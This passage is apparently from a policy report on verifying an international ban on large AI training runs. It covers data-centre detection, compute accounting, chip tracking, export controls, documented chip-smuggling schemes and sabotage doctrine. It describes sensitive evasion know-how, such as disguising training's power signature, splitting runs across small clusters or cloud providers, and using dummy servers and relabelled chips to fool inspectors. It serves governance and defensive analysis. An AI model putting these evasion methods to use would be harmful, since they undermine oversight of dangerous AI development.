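The last column matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A thousand hidden H100s could break MIRI's limit in a month but would need eight years to match a run of that size. Other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. A 10²⁷ limit would be much easier to enforce, because even 10,000 hidden H100s would need about eight years to break it, but it would probably have allowed the largest runs of early 2026.

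### What outsiders can see

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually takes an array of cooling towers or large chillers that stand out beside a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on many other buildings, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. This threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

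It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a data centre could be hidden on the seabed. Its heat would rarely show at the surface outside shallow, calm water, and listening for the machines would work only slightly better. But satellites could observe the construction, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable. Repairs would be a bigger problem for the cheat. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. A cheat would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

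Electricity records could reveal some sites that satellites miss, but investigators usually need the power company's help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. A 100-kilowatt site is much harder to find, however, because its power use looks like that of any of millions of ordinary commercial customers. A hostile government could also withhold its grid data or run the site on its own generators.

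Governments could also count the chips that factories have made and subtract those with a known owner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes making the leading producers hand over their production and sales records, which governments would compare with the computing power each country declares. This needs cooperation from the few countries that make chips, but not from the suspected country. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to hunting for data centres, partly because chips at many small sites can now work together.

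The count is still incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If these were all H100s in one place, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 42 minutes. They are surely scattered among many owners, so this is only an upper limit on what someone could be hiding. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house the chips for only 15 percent of the total. Smuggling or an untracked factory would make the count even less reliable.

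Human sources have exposed some of the most serious violations of past treaties. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 and how defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments could use espionage and whistleblower programmes with relatively little preparation. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *The Closing Window* adds that relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so other governments might notice if a state recruited many of them for a secret project. This clue would be less useful if AI systems did most of the research.

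### What a cooperating state can show

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could start this work now. It would reveal whether a state had moved its declared chips, but not whether it had others that it never declared.

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Under "compute accounting", the operator logs every job, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. At the rate used above, a 10²⁴ FLOP run takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so an operator who could disguise a tenth of them would have enough for such a run.

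Inspectors could test the log by re-running a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. If they check 300 randomly chosen chip-hours and find none falsely reported, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the total are false. But the inspectors would be handling another country's secret models, so they would need a computing facility that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

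Power meters could check for training without relying on the operator's records. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this rhythm in a site's total power draw, even when its pace drifts. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of readings from sites running finished models.

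They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked well, varying the amount of work in each step by a large amount. In its strongest form, this hid 73 percent of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed 87 percent of the runs. In tests on a small model, the disguised run also needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result, so a 29-day run would take about 56 days.

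These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data centre. Other computing jobs with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. An operator could install batteries to smooth the power draw, but inspectors could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Inspectors could instead limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. People could still use a finished model over the slow links, because text takes up little space, but ordinary training has to move far more data. The limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, but it would have to be very strict because newer training methods exchange much less data.

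*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables would compute a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the fingerprint to check whether the operator had altered it. This is meant to stop operators from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. Simple glass splitters would copy the signal, so neither country would have to trust the other's electronics. The system is still a design, and a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

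The most ambitious idea is to build the checks into the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found no agreement on whether this could work between rival states. Optimists thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both built-in checks and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The field is "tiny" and short of talent and funding, according to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report from a meeting of specialists.

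### Why compute is a weakening measure

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would not be enough if developers could build dangerous AI without them.

Algorithms could improve faster than the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, which would undermine the limit sooner. Estimates of the yearly gain range from 2 to 6 times in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and from 3 to 60 times in *The Closing Window*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10 times, but with a range from 2 to 400, and calls its method quite unreliable. The hidden cluster of 16 H100s now needs five years for a 10²⁴ run. After two years of progress, it could produce an equally capable model in 15 months at the 2-times rate, 18 days at 10 times, or 12 hours at 60 times.

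Small clusters may benefit less than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it estimates to two changes that help large runs more than small ones: a move to the transformer design used in current language models and a better balance between model size and training data. If later improvements follow the same pattern, a ban on large runs would also slow the improvement of small ones.

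A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. Chips normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps and then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who has up to two years to finish and uses only clusters too small for MIRI's draft to cover, joined by ordinary internet connections.

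| Size of run in FLOP | Small clusters needed | Hardware cost | Run at a single site that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Two unmonitored clusters could therefore break MIRI's limit, which is a serious gap in a draft meant to prevent this. The method works much less well at larger scales. The developer would have to spend $3.8 billion and install about 75,000 chips in 4,706 places without anyone noticing, and a single site could match the resulting model with about a fifth of the computing. These are predictions from a simulator, though Rahman mostly used pessimistic assumptions about how well the methods scale.

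Rahman, who works at MIRI, recommends limiting each cluster's memory as well as its speed, because a cluster with little memory can train only a small model. He also suggests chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits.

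Models can also improve after training. Reasoning models often give better answers when they compute for longer, so a legal model might become dangerous without a new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small sites running a model could together use as much computing power as one frontier data centre, with each site too small to detect.

Control becomes far harder once someone has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. A government could probably never prove that it had deleted every copy.

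Inspectors have to catch a banned run before it ends. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) points out that if they find it only after someone has copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". Ten thousand hidden H100s would finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three days, but MIRI's draft agreement gives a state five days just to answer an accusation.

### Secrecy and the joint US-China study

AI Frontiers argues that governments could avoid most of the technical problems by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would read internal messages, code and computing logs, and question employees. This would cover research and post-training as well as large training runs, and would need no new technology.

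One objection is that inspectors would learn a rival's secrets. AI Frontiers argues that those secrets already leak through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. This is a reasonable answer for private companies, but governments guard military data centres much more closely and might refuse to open them.

Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, so the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid. Politicians also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

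American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that another country can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and talks with governments and companies.

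The study is unofficial and commits neither government to anything, but joint technical work can help before governments are ready for a treaty. Daley gives the example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which used detection methods that an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing. Methods for verifying AI would have to be developed much faster.

This work has some support in both China and the United States. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model or its data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, however, doubts that the privacy features in current chips could withstand attacks by every state. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort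 to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

A right to inspect suspicious sites may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request an inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, and the accused cannot refuse. But Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that states have not used such rights against suspects backed by a great power.

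A proposal published by Uppsala University in June 2026 draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. It would create a new inspectorate to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. A sufficiently unusual pattern would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

This would remove an obstacle, though governments would probably argue about how sensitive the trigger should be. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to raise a false alarm at about one honest site in 1,000. That rate would be tolerable if an alarm led only to an inspection. A patron could also protect its client after the inspection by blocking any penalty, as the United States and China could under MIRI's draft.

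The inspectorate might also struggle to hire people who understood what they were inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### A non-party that admits no inspectors

Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could count a member's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. But a state that hasn't joined the treaty can refuse every inspection without breaking any promise.

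A state that openly refuses the ban may not hide its data centers. If it doesn't, outsiders can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, and then the number of chips. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days. Outsiders can therefore work out the most that the site could train, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers. To find that out, they would need a spy, a defector or access to the site's computers.

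If the non-party hides its chips, the difficulty of counting them depends on where it gets them. Exporting countries can count the chips they sell, but they would have to estimate the output of a state that makes its own, as China increasingly does.

Even a good estimate may leave many chips unaccounted for. Suppose analysts believe that a non-party has between 40,000 and 50,000 H100s but can find only 38,000, leaving 2,000 to 12,000 missing. The missing chips could finish a 10²⁴ run in two days to two weeks, so outsiders could not tell whether the state was staying below MIRI's limit. A 10²⁶ run would take the same chips between eight months and four years, which gives intelligence agencies much more time to find them. Without inspectors, then, outsiders have a fair chance of noticing an attempt to match the largest runs of early 2026 but very little chance of enforcing a limit as low as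 MIRI's.

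## Export controls on AI chips and the smuggling around them

A government that cannot inspect another country's data centres can still try to keep chips out of them. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022 through export controls, which ban sales of listed goods to certain buyers or require a licence for them. This is the closest existing case of denying AI hardware to a state that wants it.

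The export controls are not meant to ban dangerous AI. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, its chairman, Tim Scott, called AI a race with a winner and said that "sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American companies keep buying the chips that the controls deny to China, so China has no reason to see the controls as a shared safety rule and has a strong incentive to get around them.

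### Four narrow points in the supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design. A factory prints the design onto silicon with lithography machines, and the finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that keep it supplied with data. Very few companies lead at each step:

| Step | Leading companies | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
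| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon and Canon making older types | Netherlands, Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The United States claims authority well beyond its borders. Under its foreign direct product rule, American export law can apply to a chip made abroad if the factory used American technology to make it. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, so Washington can restrict what they make for Chinese customers. The rule works because foreign companies want to keep their American suppliers. Where that incentive is not enough, Washington has to persuade another government to act, as it persuaded the Dutch to restrict exports of ASML's older machines.

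### The rules at the end of 2026

Nvidia needs a licence to sell even its H200 chips to China. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to allow these sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* noted the contrast with a crackdown, announced at the same time, on a ring that had smuggled H200s to China. A government could hardly enforce a ban on goods while licensing their sale for a share of the revenue.

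The rules for other countries have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some trained models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and has rescinded most of it, including the export category for trained models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

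The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must follow reporting rules. To restrict remote access, the rule also requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent.

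"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. At the training speeds used earlier, that many H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to pass the limit without anyone needing a licence under this part of the rule. The threshold suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China at the frontier, but it is far too high for MIRI's ban.

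Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large contract into small ones. The rule also covers chips that were exported lawfully and later put to this use. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says that some of the government's claims about whether these earlier arrangements were legal can be disputed.

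An existing rule for chip factories works much like the equipment clauses against slave ships. It presumes that certain advanced processors are meant for data centres, and a factory working for an unapproved designer has to overcome that presumption. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to do so.

### From purchase order to delivery

The largest known smuggling case involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office.

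The scheme began with brokers who had customers in China. According to the Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers as though for its own use. The servers went to that company through Super Micro's plants in Taiwan. People working for the scheme then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, The Washington Times (2026) reports. False shipping papers hid the change of destination. MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes the indictment as also describing "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". An inspector who counted boxes in the right warehouse could therefore have missed the diversion.

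Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw was arrested in March, and Chang was still a fugitive when the indictment became public.

A Texas case shows a simpler method. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips (Bloomberg Tax, *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China*, 2025). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) says that two other men, Benlin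 Yuan and Fanyue Gong, allegedly worked with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong.

In a third case, federal agents arrested the head of a California technology company over $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors say the servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

These sums are easier to judge as chips. At the price used earlier, $500,000 for 16 H100s, one chip costs about $31,000:

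| Case | Value | Equivalent in H100s | Time to train 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | $160 million | 5,000 | 6 days |
| California | $300 million | 10,000 | 3 days |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 9 hours |

The last row is an upper limit, because the Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and some of them may not have gone to China. Servers also contain costly parts besides the AI chips, and newer chips cost more than H100s. But even a tenth of the Super Micro figure would be a serious breach of a ban with a limit as low as MIRI's.

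### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the researchers had to rely largely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The low estimate would be enough H100s to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in nine and a half months, and the median would be enough to do it in three weeks. But smugglers sell to many buyers, so no single developer is likely to have had that many chips.

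The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and found in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. By the same conversion, that is about 32,000 H100s, or 128,000 a year if the pace continued. The annual figure is close to the think tank's median, but it covers a different year, and sales had probably jumped because the United States had just tightened its rules.

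Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators find. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under Trump, with alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. More cases could mean more smuggling or better policing. But the cases rule out the lowest estimates of smuggling, and Nvidia has had to change its account. Representative Gregory Meeks said after an 11-hour closed interview on 1 December that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China (Gioino, 2026). In his prepared statement, Huang had said that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had not diverted any.

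### Shell companies, re-exports and rented chips

A shell company hides the real buyer. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as the buyer of servers meant for someone else, much as the Spanish schooner Sirse carried Portuguese papers. Once investigators prove who the real buyer was, the false paperwork gives no legal protection.

Re-export exploits a gap between two countries' laws. The first sale may be lawful, and only the shipment out of the second country breaks American law. Buyers can also get the chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based there had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

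Of the ways around the controls, renting chips abroad is the closest to sailing under another state's flag. The chips are in Malaysia or Singapore, under the local government's authority, and the Chinese customer needs no forged papers. The November rule addresses this by basing the restriction on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters instead of where the chips are. Palmerston had used a similar test when he held that a slave trader's nationality depended on where the trader lived and did business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents this as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping hardware.

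Washington still needs help from the host country. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents inspected Megaspeed's site that month with Singaporean officers. Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned Megaspeed's chief executive and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue in both countries.

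The case also shows how slowly a government can act against a company it suspects. The Commerce Department can send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for sales to a named customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and blocked the company voluntarily. If that is right, Nvidia could legally keep selling to Megaspeed for at least a year after the investigation began, unless it knew the chips would be diverted.

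### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they had gone to a forbidden country. Congress is considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act, and Tim Scott endorsed the package for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

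One method uses the delay of a signal to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is inconclusive because the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, and even a correct location doesn't show who is renting the chip.

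The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company already offers customers software that can indicate which country their chips are in. On 30 November Nvidia announced closer oversight of how customers deploy and use its products. This includes tracking, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

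The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a cheat could otherwise move the evidence before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case support the argument.

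### Stopping cargo at sea

A government may want to stop a shipment that has already left. Le Louis required a foreign warship to get the flag state's consent before boarding a ship, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea largely keeps that rule.

Under the exceptions in Article 110, a warship may board a ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, having no nationality, or having the warship's own nationality while showing a foreign flag or none. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation. The inclusion of slave trading means that Britain eventually won in general law the right of visit that France and the United States had refused it. The exceptions do not cover carrying weapons or computer chips.

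In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea on its way from North Korea. The ship showed no flag and its crew had covered its name, so the Spanish could board it as a ship without nationality. They found fifteen Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and two days later the United States let the ship go. The White House said it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the missiles, since no law forbade North Korea to sell them or Yemen to buy them.

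The United States responded in 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments promise to use their existing powers against shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It also signed boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's three largest ship registries. An American officer who suspects a ship is carrying such a cargo asks its flag state for permission to board. Under the agreements with Liberia and Panama, two hours without an answer counts as consent. Like Britain, which spent years negotiating search treaties one flag at a time, the United States has made a separate agreement with each flag state, but its procedure is much faster.

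None of these agreements covers AI chips as such. An AI ban would need new agreements with the flag states and would also have to make the cargo unlawful. Otherwise a navy that found 10,000 chips bound for a non-party might have to release them, as the United States released the So San's missiles.

### Why boarding rights matter less for chips

AI chips usually travel by air because they are worth so much for their weight. A packed server with eight H100s weighs about 170 kilograms. A large cargo aircraft carrying 100 tonnes could hold nearly 600 of these servers, or about 4,700 chips. That many chips could pass MIRI's training limit in just over six days. All the chips in the Hao Global case would have filled about one such aircraft.

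Nobody can board an aircraft in flight, and over the high seas it falls under the authority of the state that registered it. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, lets a state search foreign aircraft when they land or take off. A state can also order an aircraft in its own airspace to land if it has reasonable grounds to suspect serious misuse. Under a later amendment, however, governments must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative have promised to make suspect aircraft land for inspection or refuse them passage. A pilot can often avoid an unfriendly country by flying around it.

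So the most important state is the one where the cargo is loaded. Its customs officers can open the boxes without any right of search at sea, but if they don't cooperate, a navy can do little about cargo that leaves by air. Boarding agreements would be more useful against transformers, generators and other heavy equipment for data centres, but these have so many lawful uses that a boarding party would struggle to show where they were going.

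### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese developers have given some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Smuggling is further evidence, since nobody would pay brokers and risk prison for chips that were easy to replace. Chinese factories still make comparable chips at a higher cost and with many more failures, as AEI found, largely because they lack ASML's best machines.

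DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy the first American export rules. The United States extended the rules to cover the H800 in 2023, but only after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them. The scarcity of chips also gave developers a reason to find methods that need less computing. If those methods spread, they would weaken all limits on computing, including any set by treaty.

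Huang has called the controls a failure because they gave Chinese chipmakers customers and government support. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. He had an obvious interest in selling more chips there, but his explanation is plausible, because a Chinese AI company that could buy freely from Nvidia had little reason to put up with a worse domestic chip and help its maker improve it.

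However, China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first restrictions on AI chips. It also seems to prefer domestic chips even when American ones are available, if Bessent is right about why Chinese companies ordered few H200s. Lifting the controls might therefore no longer win back the market Nvidia lost.

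Both effects are probably real, but the controls made computing scarcer for Chinese developers within a year or two, while a domestic industry takes a decade or more to build. For a government that wants to win a race, a delay of a year or two may justify the controls even if they encourage that industry. A ban meant to last for decades would need a supply that China could not replace, and the controls have given China a stronger reason to replace it. Lithography machines are the better thing to restrict for that purpose, because a country denied only chips can build its own factories, but those factories cannot easily catch up without the machines.

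## Sabotage and military strikes against AI projects

Export controls can slow a rival's AI project but not stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that governments will also turn to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, since the winner might be able to dominate or destroy everyone else. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

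Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts before its rival's project is finished, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The draft agreements to ban superintelligence contain similar escalating penalties, but MAIM doesn't require a treaty.

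*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may arise by default. It cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, which did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

The threat of sabotage or attack can deter a developer only if the rival can detect the project in time, disable it, and convince the developer that it would do so.

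### Seeing the project in time

Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human researchers and design their own successors. This would take enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Most AI companies also have such poor security that foreign spies could learn a good deal.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that chips and buildings are a poor guide to AI progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had relied on better algorithms instead of more hardware. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, analysts might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new model design until it was too late. A government that thinks missing such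 an advance would be fatal will be tempted to act on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may strike first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposed trigger comes too late. Once AI systems can do research unaided, the remaining steps might happen too quickly for a foreign government to notice, decide and attack. AI's share of research also rises gradually, so there is no single day on which AI reaches that point. Hendrycks and his coauthors hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspectors to see.

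*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. It also argues that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

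That example is weaker than it looks. The United States is vague about how it would respond to an attack on its power grid, but everyone would know that the power had failed, whereas other governments might not know that a recursion had happened.

MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could see a breach sooner, but the rule would in effect be a ban backed by force, and it would forbid far more, including AI work with no direct connection to superintelligence.

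### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy targets for a state. The data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. A rival could also attack the few suppliers of the best chips. Developers could protect themselves, but doing so would take time and money away from research.

MIRI expects attacks to delay AI projects but do little more. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are harder to hit all at once, because different companies run different hardware in different places and can cut the power when they notice an attack. In the war games that MIRI analyst David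 Abecassis had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a more basic problem raised by three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. A state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of destruction does little to discourage it from trying.

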